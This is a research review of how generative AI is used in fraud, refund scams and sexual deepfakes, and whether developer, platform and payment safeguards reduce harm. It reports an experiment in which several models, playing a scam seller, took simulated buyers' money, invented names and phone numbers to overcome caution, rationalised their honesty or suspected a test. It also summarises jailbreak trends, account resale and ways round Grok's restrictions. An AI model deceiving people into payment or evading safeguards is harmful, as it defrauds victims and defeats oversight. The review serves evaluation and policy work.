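*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI was writing 51% of spam by April 2025, but only 14% of business email compromise (reported in Okeke, 2025). The researchers worked with the security company Barracuda to examine unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025 (Okeke, 2025). They inferred AI use from the text with a detector, after measuring how often it mistook human writing for AI.

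These figures are shares of messages and don't measure how many people fell for them. According to Digital Terminal's *Over Half of Spam Emails Are Now AI-Generated, Barracuda Research Reveals*, attackers seemed to use AI mainly to refine their wording rather than to change tactics. If AI-written generic emails get about as many clicks as human ones, as they did at the German university, the AI share of spam could rise from zero to half without adding any victims. Asaf Cidon, who worked on the study, told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that AI spam was not a worry as long as it remained text.

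The FBI's AI category comes closer to measuring harm because it includes financial losses. It covers 22,364 complaints from 2025 and depends largely on victims noticing and mentioning AI. Each average below is the total loss reported to the FBI divided by the number of complaints.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
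|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | 7.3% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance | $19 million | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Employment | $13 million | 3.5% | $18,000 | $15,000 |

AI-related complaints show higher average losses than other complaints for investment fraud and business email compromise, but not for romance or technical support scams. If AI made scams more lucrative, losses might be higher in every category. The higher averages may also have other causes. People who lose a lot of money may look harder at how it happened, and so be more likely to notice that AI was involved. The average for business email compromise is based on only 135 complaints, so a few large thefts could dominate it.

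The FBI takes the gap between $632 million and the $8.6 billion total for investment scams as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The insiders' accounts support this. But if nearly every large gang uses AI, we can't tell from its use in a given scam whether the victim would have lost the money anyway.

The losses attributed to cloned voices and faces are small. In a "distress" scam, the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, and voice cloning can make the caller sound like that relative. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to such scams in 2025. Fraudsters ran "grandparent" scams of this kind before voice cloning existed, and the FBI does not compare calls with and without a cloned voice. Romance-scam victims sometimes insist on a video call, and scam compounds used to need a stand-in who resembled the photographs. Most of the insiders interviewed since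 mid-2024 said that face-swapped calls were now routine. The FBI also describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, usually to get into a company's computer network rather than to steal from it directly.

Professionals who fight online abuse tend to see a large effect. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), 43 specialists reported that AI greatly increases the scale and speed of attacks. They may well be right about the number of attempts, but attempts could rise steeply without a matching rise in losses if most of the extra messages reach people who ignore them.

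### Faked photographs and refunds

In refund fraud, producing convincing content was the bottleneck. Chinese shopping platforms often refund a buyer who sends a photograph of damaged goods, without asking for the goods back. This saves return shipping on cheap or perishable items, but it also means that a dishonest buyer needs only a convincing photograph to get the money. The buyer doesn't need to win anyone's trust over weeks or launder the proceeds, because the platform itself returns the payment.

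Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, interviewed 17 people who had worked for merchants and 13 who had worked for platforms (one had done both). Interviewees described AI images of mould on durians, cracks in shoes and phone cases snapped in half. One seller found that a buyer had used the same fake photograph to claim compensation from four shops. Interviewees also reported buyers who actually damaged products, tearing clothes and breaking mirrors. Before AI, a dishonest buyer had to do this or know how to edit photographs, but can now fake the damage with a one-line instruction.

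The time saved by generative AI matters because the refunds are small. A platform worker said that refund claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) generally go through without a check. If a buyer values an hour at 30 yuan, spending half an hour editing a photo would cancel out the gain from a fake 15-yuan claim, but a minute with an image generator would use only half a yuan of the buyer's time. Contesting the claim takes the seller far more work. One fruit seller earned about 1 yuan per order, so gathering evidence for an appeal was never worth the labour.

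To rely less on the buyer's photograph, sellers ask for a video or more angles, which several interviewees said fraudsters usually can't supply. But honest buyers often decline to make videos too, and better video generators will weaken this check. Sellers may instead offer a refund only if the buyer returns the product. One seller noticed that suspicious buyers refuse returns and exchanges because they only want the money. Requiring a return is harder to defeat with AI, but it is expensive for a 15-yuan box of fruit, and some fraudsters send back a different item or have the courier return the parcel to them once the refund arrives.

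The interviews explain why AI helps here, but they don't measure how much refund fraud has grown. The sellers often could not tell whether a photograph was fake, and they have an interest in blaming fraud for refunds. Counts of refund claims from before and after image generators became common, on platforms that do and don't require returns, would be much stronger evidence.

### Uplift by type of fraud

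None of these studies compares how much money similar victims lost with and without AI, so "shown" in the table means that researchers measured an effect on clicks or costs.

| Type of fraud | Uplift from AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing and spam | Absent in the best test | AI and human emails drew similar click rates |
| Personalised phishing | Shown | More clicks than generic emails, at about 3 cents each |
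| Romance and investment scams | Plausible | AI won more trust in a small experiment; gangs use it daily, but with human workers |
| Business email compromise | Plausible | Personalisation should help, but AI wrote only 14% of these emails by April 2025 |
| Voice-clone distress calls | Plausible | A familiar voice should persuade, but reported losses are small |
| Refund fraud with faked photographs | Very plausible, size unknown | The image alone can release the money, and AI removes the skill needed to fake it |

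## Do AI companies' safeguards stop fraudsters?

Safeguards make AI slower and less reliable for fraudsters, but they rarely stop someone who is willing to try several models from using it. When ten current models played the seller in the same simple scam, one refused every time, and several others took the buyer's money in most conversations. Amateur criminals complain on forums that safeguards get in their way, but organised scam groups use the same companies' models every day.

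### What each safeguard can see

| Safeguard | What it examines | Main weakness against fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request and the conversation so far | A scam message can look like honest business |
| Filters | Each input and output, using separate software | Strict filters also block honest users |
| Monitoring | Activity across an account, or several linked accounts | It finds abuse only after it has begun |
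| Account bans | Accounts that monitoring has flagged | The abuser can open or buy another account |
| Identity and location checks | Who is signing up, and from where | Borrowed identities, hidden locations and resold accounts |

In refusal training, the developer trains a model before release on examples of harmful requests until it tends to decline them. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep this tendency, although further training can remove it. The other safeguards run on the hosting company's servers, so they don't affect someone who runs a model on their own computer.

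Refusals and filters are mostly applied to one conversation at a time, so they can miss a scam message that looks legitimate on its own. Monitoring can detect patterns across accounts, such as 30 new accounts translating the same parcel-delivery notice into 12 languages. But the pattern may take days to emerge, and some victims will have paid by then.

Location checks are easy to evade. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the users behind one influence campaign hid their location with VPNs.

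### Will a chatbot run a scam?

The experiment behind the cost figures for the free-furniture scam mainly tested whether models would run it. Squire gave ten models a plain description of the seller's job, without a jailbreak or the word "scam". Each model held 30 conversations with each of four simulated buyers. The most trusting buyer needed only an account to pay into, while the most guarded wanted evidence of a real, traceable person before sending money. The same model played both seller and buyer.

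The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%. The table leaves out five conversations that settled nothing.

| Model (developer) | Refused, or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer walked away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 13 | 99 | 4 | 3 |
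| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 0 | 92 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0 | 89 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 |
| Muse (Meta) | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus (Anthropic) | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok (xAI) | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scammer needs only one model that complies, so the most compliant models matter more than the average. DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, Nemotron and Qwen mostly ran the scam as described. All five are open-weight models, and Squire reached them through hosting companies other than their developers, so the developers had no account to monitor or ban. DeepSeek, GLM, Nemotron and Qwen also cost less than half a cent per successful payment, compared with about 13 cents for Opus.

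A company's record on one kind of abuse is a weak predictor of its record on another. Grok was the only model to refuse every conversation, yet its image generator made sexual images of real people on request in early 2026.

### Refusing the scammer or protecting the buyer

In 120 conversations each, 90 of GPT's buyers lost money, compared with 78 of Sonnet's and 25 of Opus's. Counting refusals would make the three models look almost equally unsafe, because GPT and Sonnet never refused or warned the buyer, and Opus did so only seven times. The difference in losses came from conversations in which the model kept playing the seller but agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. The furniture never arrives, so that buyer loses nothing. Squire therefore argues that tests of this kind should measure what happens to the other person's money.

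GPT made concessions only to the most guarded buyer. It took money from the other three buyers in all 90 conversations with them. Scammers look for trusting victims, as Herley's model predicts, so these concessions protect the people who least need protection. Opus did better, agreeing to payment on delivery in 62 of its 90 conversations with those three buyers.

In the profit model, concessions like these lower the conversion rate. Scammers may also take longer to notice them than a refusal, which makes it immediately clear that they need to try another model. But a scammer who checks for payments would soon notice the concessions.

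Some models took the buyer's money even after describing the exchange as a possible scam in their reasoning or messages. Models acting as the seller gave such descriptions in 472 conversations, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them. The models often justified this by citing their own supposed honesty. Sonnet, for example, reasoned that it intended to deliver the furniture, which did not exist. Training a model to be honest may not be enough if the model can convince itself that the scammer's story is true.

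The buyer's caution helped, but some models lied to overcome it. The guarded buyer paid in 21% of conversations where the seller played along, compared with 87–92% for the other three buyers. Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM made up names or phone numbers to reassure the guarded buyer. Kimi gave this buyer a phone number 16 times, and the buyer paid every time.

These percentages can't predict how many people would pay. The simulated buyers were told to want the furniture and to pay once the seller met their conditions, and they knew they were in a simulation. Each model played both buyer and seller, so a model that was more suspicious as a buyer would also look safer as a seller. Muse's buyers sometimes dismissed a genuine safety warning as an attempt to hijack their instructions, which a human buyer would have no reason to do. Some sellers, most often Opus and Kimi, also suspected a test, which may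 have made the results look slightly safer than they should.

The experiment also provides little evidence about monitoring. A real scammer using one account for thousands of conversations would repeat the same instructions and payment details, which a hosting company could look for. Squire's test ran 120 conversations per model, which gave the companies little to detect.

### How much help do would-be fraudsters get?

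In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models as advisers to a human criminal. They asked 14 models for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Each test covered six stages, from planning the crime to expanding it, with two questions per stage. Some versions of the tests stated the criminal purpose, while others hid it behind an innocent one. Another language model graded the answers on a six-point scale that the researchers had developed with law-enforcement and policy experts.

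The models usually gave little that would help a criminal. In 88.5% of the 20,088 evaluations, the model refused, gave no answer or offered only generic information. Ready-to-use material appeared in 5.6% of answers. On a separate scale for information, 67.5% of answers offered no more than the experts would expect from a basic web search.

Safeguards seem to explain much of this. Two of the 14 models were open-weight models that third parties retrained to remove the safeguards, and 22.5% of their answers contained ready-to-use material. One was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. On questions with a disguised purpose, it averaged 3.26 out of 6 for usable material, the highest score of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model with its safeguards intact, averaged 1.45.

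Hiding the purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points. In the identity-theft tests, which involved more technical questions, the score rose from 1.17, close to total refusal, to 1.89. It rose less for romance scams and executive impersonation, where models already gave slightly more help to someone who admitted planning a crime. Simple jailbreaks that tried to override the model's general instructions had no detectable effect, but the researchers did not test the methods a skilled attacker would use.

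The models in Squire's study took part in fraud far more readily than those in Mai and colleagues' study, probably in large part because the tasks differed. Mai and colleagues asked about many steps of a crime, including ways to avoid detection, and an honest person has little reason to ask about some of these. Squire asked for ordinary messages about furniture. A model trained to spot criminal questions may still write such messages for a scam. The two studies also used different models, since those in Mai and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier.

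Fraudsters can ask more than once, so many could get help even if only a small share of answers are useful. If each answer had an independent 5.6% chance of being ready to use, someone who asked 20 times would have a 68% chance of getting at least one ready-to-use answer. In practice, some models and questions produce useful answers much more often than others, so a fraudster who learns which ones work best would need fewer attempts.

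The 5.6% figure also depends heavily on one developer, because Claude models, tested at several reasoning settings, made up more than half of the configurations. The study had no comparison group of people using a search engine, so it can't show how much faster or better a fraudster would work with a chatbot. It also covered only text, not forged documents or fake photographs.

### What criminals do with AI

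Laboratory tests show how models respond to researchers, but not what criminals use them for. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) investigated this in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by studying online forums where people discuss hacking, fraud and ways to make easy money. They searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025.

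The researchers used software to sort the threads into topics and read 3,203 of them closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model selected the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The threads the model selected were longer and more detailed, but by themselves they would have made AI coding seem far more common on the forums than it was.

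AI had caught on mainly in schemes that already relied on automation and earned little from each attempt. Forum members used it to fill websites with text that would attract advertising revenue, run social media bots, write cheap e-books and produce logos and marketing for dubious cryptocurrencies. Some used it in romance scams to hold conversations, create images or clone voices. Even these uses took a lot of manual work, partly because platforms penalised or banned obvious AI content.

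AI saved coding time for people who could already program. Beginners gained little, because they could already download ready-made hacking tools and lacked the knowledge to fix AI's mistakes. The researchers found no credible account of a forum member using AI to discover a new security flaw.

Wider use of AI also increased competition. Some people running romance scams complained that targets had grown suspicious of automated messages, or preferred to talk to something they knew was a chatbot. Some advised others to hold fewer, more personal conversations and charge more.

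### Disappointment with "dark AI"

From 2023, sellers advertised "dark AI" products such as WormGPT, which they described as chatbots without safeguards, often with extra training on criminal material. News reports and security companies presented these products as a serious threat. Hughes and colleagues found many forum requests for free access and much speculation, but no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with the products. When one well-known product closed, people who identified themselves as its developers called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model that anyone could download.

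Interest in these products fell after early 2024, as forum members turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. By the end of the year, they were complaining that jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week, although many considered DeepSeek's safeguards weaker. Some moved to older open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model doesn't change. They found these models slower and less capable, and needed good hardware to run them.

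Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to hinder large-scale use, even though individuals can get round them. For example, if each jailbreak lasted seven days and finding the next one took three, an automated scam that relied on jailbreaks would work only 70% of the time. The interruptions would hardly matter to someone who wanted a single email.

This conclusion is plausible, but the forum evidence can't separate the effect of safeguards from other reasons for low use. Hughes and colleagues themselves argue that most cybercrime needs little technical skill and that existing ready-made tools are good enough, so many criminals might have ignored AI even without safeguards. Dark AI products had no safeguards and still disappointed their users, but at least one ran on a weak model, so we can infer little from its failure about what criminals would do with a leading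 model that never refused.

Capable, unrestricted open-weight models would provide a better test. If forum members widely adopted them for tasks that mainstream models refuse, that would suggest safeguards had been holding the members back. It would also help to track what sellers charge for images that mainstream tools refuse to make, as Hughes and colleagues suggest, since a higher price would mean that safeguards were making the images harder to produce.

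### The forums in 2026

A later sample extended the data to 10 July 2026 and brought the total to 175,290 threads. From January, large numbers of forum members started using Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers were doing. They used it mostly to write ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and many people who finished a project couldn't find a way to make money from it.

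Jailbreaks still circulated but had become more elaborate, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that the companies' countermeasures were fairly successful. Forum members also discussed AI agents, mainly for dull administrative work and running bots. They increasingly used racks of mobile phones to get round the limits technology companies place on each device.

The study covers forums that anyone can join and leaves out private groups and larger criminal organisations. Some communities may also have moved to Telegram or Discord, and people who find a profitable method have reason to keep it quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed these crimes, they would expect to see people selling the tools or teaching the method, as happened with earlier innovations. This argument is reasonable for amateurs, who buy tools and advice from one another, but weaker for a gang that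 can commission its own software.

Scam compounds in Myanmar used specialised programs built on American AI models, chiefly ChatGPT and Gemini, according to ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme *Frontline*. The programs let scammers write in dozens of languages and let managers watch their workers. One trafficked man said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month.

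Buyers of these programs received tens of millions of dollars, according to an analysis of cryptocurrency payments. That is their total income, much of which they might have earned without AI. But the investigation shows that safeguards had not stopped a large scam operation from using leading models.

### What fraudsters use instead

If one company refuses a fraudster's requests or bans them, they can switch to a less restrictive model or an open-weight one, or go to a reseller. Resellers sell access to other people's accounts or to accounts they opened themselves under false details.

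Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in chatbot accounts, along with requests for help in evading bans. Some buyers simply want a cheap premium account because they keep reaching their usage limits. In 2026 the researchers also saw a marked increase in people selling fake access to Claude. These scams add a cost for buyers who can't tell real access from fake, especially newcomers without trusted contacts.

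Resellers can also be vulnerable to the companies they depend on. Hughes and colleagues cite 2023 research by Lin and colleagues on 212 services that sold jailbroken AI, all of which relied on eight underlying services. If the market still works this way, a few companies could disrupt hundreds of sellers by cutting off their access, at least until the sellers switched to models they could run themselves.

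The clearest recent sign of substitution comes from attacks on organisations' computer networks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency linked this to freely available hacking software combined with either cheap, capable open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. Both routes get round commercial safeguards, and they are the hardest for supply-side measures to block.

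This increase began after the Cambridge forum data end, so the finding that AI had changed little may already be out of date for hacking. The increase is weaker evidence about scams, because software that tests thousands of computers for a known weakness doesn't have to win anyone's trust or persuade them to send money. The NCSC also said that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability and that basic security would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals.

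### What account bans catch

AI companies publish reports on the abusers they have banned. The most detailed recent fraud case is in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which describes a network that probably operated around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Its members posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens.

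The network also used ChatGPT to run the compound. Staff created job advertisements that promised flights and accommodation, and kept records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. Monitoring such conversations could help investigators understand how a gang works, even if the gang later switches to another model.

OpenAI began its investigation after a tip from WhatsApp, and passed what it learned to other companies and the authorities. Sharing this information may have mattered more than the bans, because a messaging service that closes a scammer's accounts also cuts off conversations with victims. In such cases, a supply-side safeguard provides the information for a demand-side measure.

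OpenAI disrupted all the networks covered in its *Scam operations* (2025) within three months. They probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their opening messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that banned users had used ChatGPT alongside other tools, such as social media accounts, to pose as a dating agency, law firms and US officials.

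The number of bans is a poor measure of how much harm they prevented. If a company bans 1,000 scam accounts one year and 2,000 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it. The number may also rise because one gang opens a new account after every ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that abusers increasingly seemed to use several companies' models, and that one influence operation, probably from Russia, had come back. A ban may delay a gang by only a few minutes if the gang has other models ready.

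The losses may also be unknown. In the Poipet case, OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of people. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but the company couldn't verify this and didn't know the total losses or how much of them depended on AI.

The scammers' income would be better evidence. Many scams collect cryptocurrency, and analysts can often trace payments to the wallets of a known group. Researchers could compare a banned network's income before and after the ban with that of similar networks that kept their accounts. If only the banned network's income fell, and it stayed lower for months, that would suggest the ban had prevented losses, provided police or messaging services had not acted against the network at the same time.

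## Did restricting image tools reduce sexual deepfakes?

In January 2026, the social network X stopped its chatbot, Grok, from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Sexualised images soon made up a much smaller share of the pictures Grok posted on X. It is far less certain that people made fewer sexual deepfakes overall, because Grok's own website kept producing them, and "nudify" apps and websites, which undress people in photographs, seem to have drawn more visitors in late 2026 than a year earlier.

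### Why sexual deepfakes differ from fraud

A scam message costs nobody money until a victim pays, so a bank still has a chance to stop the loss, but a sexual deepfake can do harm as soon as it exists. Stopping people from making the image prevents that harm. Once the image exists, later measures can only stop people from sharing it.

Many people make these images for reasons other than money. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) examined online requests for the images and found motives of sexual gratification, control and power, with some users wanting to humiliate a woman in public. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes a community on the anonymous forum 4chan that makes such images for free. Blocking payments takes nothing from these people, but they lose their audience if the images are removed from public view.

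Lack of skill is a bigger barrier to making sexual deepfakes than to writing scam emails. Hughes and colleagues distinguish harms that require specialists to adapt a model from harms that a public tool such as Grok enables "out of the box". Restricting a public tool should stop casual users who can't set up an open-weight image model themselves. But nudify apps remove the need for that skill, often for as little as $1 per image. The effect of restricting a mainstream tool therefore depends on how many of its users would seek out these apps.

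### The surge on X

Users of X needed no jailbreak to have Grok alter someone else's photograph. They could ask in a reply to the photograph, and Grok posted the result publicly. xAI owned both the chatbot and the social network. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, 95% of the posts that called on Grok were replies to other people's posts, and 83% of the users asking for images appeared to be men.

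These requests grew through December 2025. On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, *New York Times*). People had already been using Grok to undress others in images for weeks, so the fourteenfold increase probably came more from publicity than from any new capability.

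The *Times* ran 525,000 of the images through AI classifiers, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the full set were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 that about 3 million were sexualised. Its figure is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

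Most of these were not nudes. The Center's count included people in underwear or swimwear, for example. The Center also didn't check the original photographs or whether the people in them had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million may therefore show people who were already wearing a bikini or who had asked for the picture themselves.

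Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok over one day, compared with an average of 79 from the five other leading deepfake websites. A count of new images on websites would miss most of what nudify apps make, because these apps usually deliver their images privately.

### What changed after the restrictions

X imposed two restrictions within a week. The table combines measurements from Conger and colleagues and from AI Forensics. Sources differ by a day on when each restriction began.

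| Date | Restriction | What researchers and reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December – 1 January | None | 53% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal clothing |
| 8–9 January | Only paying subscribers could make images through X | The number of images fell significantly; verified users made almost all of them, up from 22% |
| 13–14 January | No new announcement | Under 10% of images showed people in minimal clothing |
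| 14–15 January | Grok's X account stopped editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
| 19–20 January | None on Grok's website | Most of 2,000 conversations there involved nudity or sexual activity |

The fall on X was probably very large. If verified users, who had made 22% of the images, carried on at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the paywall alone would have cut the number of images by 78%. If the share showing people in minimal clothing also fell from 53% to 10%, the number of such images would have dropped by about 96%. AI Forensics gives no count of images after the paywall, and the actual drop could be smaller because some people may have subscribed to continue.

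The paywall also made users easier to trace. CIR's *Grok'd* argues that someone who has given billing details can't easily return after a ban. It analysed 1,625 requests from one hour on 7 January. A few accounts made a substantial proportion of them, and more than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording that a simple filter could have caught. But within 15 minutes on 9 January, CIR's analysts found two workarounds that people were using to make sexual images of children.

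It isn't clear which restriction contributed most to the decline. The share of images with minimal clothing had already fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, before or just as X announced its block. X may have switched the block on early, or paying users may have wanted different pictures. Outside pressure was growing too. Musk had threatened consequences for users who made illegal content, and on 12 January Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. The craze, which had started with a joke, might also have faded by itself. Researchers had no similar platform without restrictions to compare X with, so they can't separate these causes.

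### Did the abuse move elsewhere?

*Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that people could get round the restrictions on X simply by using Grok's own website and app, which the restrictions didn't cover. Material that AI Forensics found on the website included deepfakes of politicians and images of people who might be children. AI Forensics had no matching sample from before the restrictions, so it couldn't tell whether use of the website had risen.

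Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced its curbs, and it produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had said the images would be used to degrade the person. In a later round, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 requests. The fall from 82% to 67% could be chance, given so few requests. In June, the deepfake researcher Henry Ajder said Grok still fell short of other mainstream tools, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

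Some users may have moved to nudify apps. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report by Patane for the research company Graphika, describes X users who replied to altered pictures of women by asking Grok which app could make such pictures. Grok named several nudify services and linked to them.

Visits to nudify websites also rose. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (Indicator, 2025) reports that ten of the top sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, Indicator, 2026) reports that the ten most visited sites received over 38 million in October 2026. The two lists may cover different sites, so the real increase could be well below fourfold.

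Even a real increase wouldn't prove that X's restrictions sent people to these sites, because the Grok scandal also publicised the idea of undressing people with AI, and the tools improved, notably by adding video. The evidence for displacement would be stronger if visits had jumped in the days after 8 January, particularly from countries where many people had been using Grok this way. Without daily figures for the nudify sites, it is impossible to say how much of the fall on X was a fall in the total.

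### The business of nudify apps

The people who run nudify apps want to make money, unlike many of their users. Most let customers try the service free and then charge for more images. In July 2025, Indicator estimated that the industry might be worth up to $36 million a year. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that apps in the Apple and Google stores that can undress people in images had earned $117 million from 705 million downloads. These apps often do other things too, such as swapping faces, so much of that income may have come from harmless uses.

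This gives the industry two layers of demand, one from operators and one from users. Cutting off an operator's advertising or payments is a demand-side measure against the operator. If the app closes as a result, the same measure works like a supply-side measure against a user who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate.

Removing advertisements has done little so far. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for these tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, although Meta had promised in June that year to act against them. Patane says operators adapted by using vaguer wording and harmless-looking web addresses that led to the real site. On X, about 45,000 accounts, very probably automated, promoted a single service.

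Even a complete advertising ban might have a limited effect. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked at how people reached the ten largest sites:

| Route to the site | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Going there directly | 52.4% |
| Search engines | 25.0% |
| Links from other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 2.7% |

Social media and display advertisements together brought in about 6% of visits, a quarter as many as search engines. Their influence is probably greater, since someone who discovers a site through an advertisement may later return directly. But Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* also found that mostly smaller services advertised on social media, while the biggest relied on adult websites, content creators and repeat customers.

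Many promoters of nudify sites earn commission on the customers they send. One service claims its partners have made $2.6 million this way, a figure Patane couldn't verify. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of six Reddit forums, found that most of the top ten promoters shared referral links for more than one app. If one app closes, these promoters can send the same customers to another.

App stores have been more effective, after several attempts. Apple and Google removed dozens of apps after press coverage, but nudify apps were still easy to find when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched the stores in March 2026. By June the same searches no longer returned them, and Indicator reported that month that the two companies had removed 43 apps it had flagged. Apps may come back under new names and descriptions, which searches for the old terms could miss.

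### Hosting and payments

Nudify websites can operate without an app store, but they rely on other companies for services such as hosting and login. *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, by Lakatos and Mantzarlis, reviewed 85 of these sites in 2025. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivered content for 62 of them, and 53 let users log in with a Google account. Legal action and platform moderation had closed some sites, but Lakatos and Mantzarlis judged the industry as a whole "remarkably resilient".

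Cutting off services could still help despite that resilience, because the largest providers have rarely done it. In December 2026, Mantzarlis found that leading sites were still using Cloudflare and Google. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that a small number of connected operators run many of the sites on shared hosting. A hosting company could take down several sites at once by dropping one of these groups, though the group could then move to a more tolerant host.

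MrDeepFakes, a forum for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. It closed in 2025, saying that a service provider had dropped it and that it wouldn't reopen. The closure removed a marketplace and an audience more than a tool. People could still share such images in the 4chan community, which, unlike MrDeepFakes, doesn't limit its targets to celebrities.

Payment restrictions have mainly changed how customers pay. Many sites display the logos of familiar payment companies but send the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Some accept Telegram Stars, the messaging app Telegram's currency, which users can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. These workarounds probably lose the sites some customers, but if they were seriously hurting the business, one might expect prices to rise. The lowest price in 2026 was $1 per image, which doesn't suggest scarcity,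 but there is no comparable earlier price, so a rise can't be ruled out.

Payment companies had a quicker effect on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Its users had uploaded thousands of add-ons that let a general model reproduce a particular person's likeness. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites an article by the technology news site 404 Media calling the ban a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual AI pornography. Civitai's card processor dropped the site anyway because it still allowed other sexually explicit AI images.

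The ban made the add-ons harder to find, but they remained available. Within two months, 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site. Civitai's case shows that payment companies can change a legitimate business's rules within weeks. They have less power over operators willing to take cryptocurrency, and none over people who share files for free. The effect of payment cut-offs has been measured better for spam merchants, because those merchants had to collect money from ordinary shoppers.

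### The European ban

The European Union's ban on nudification tools, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is a supply-side measure. It prohibits selling, providing or using an AI system to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (legal text quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The ban covers both tools built for this purpose and general tools sold without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). An image generator like Grok is therefore not exempt merely because it has other uses. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

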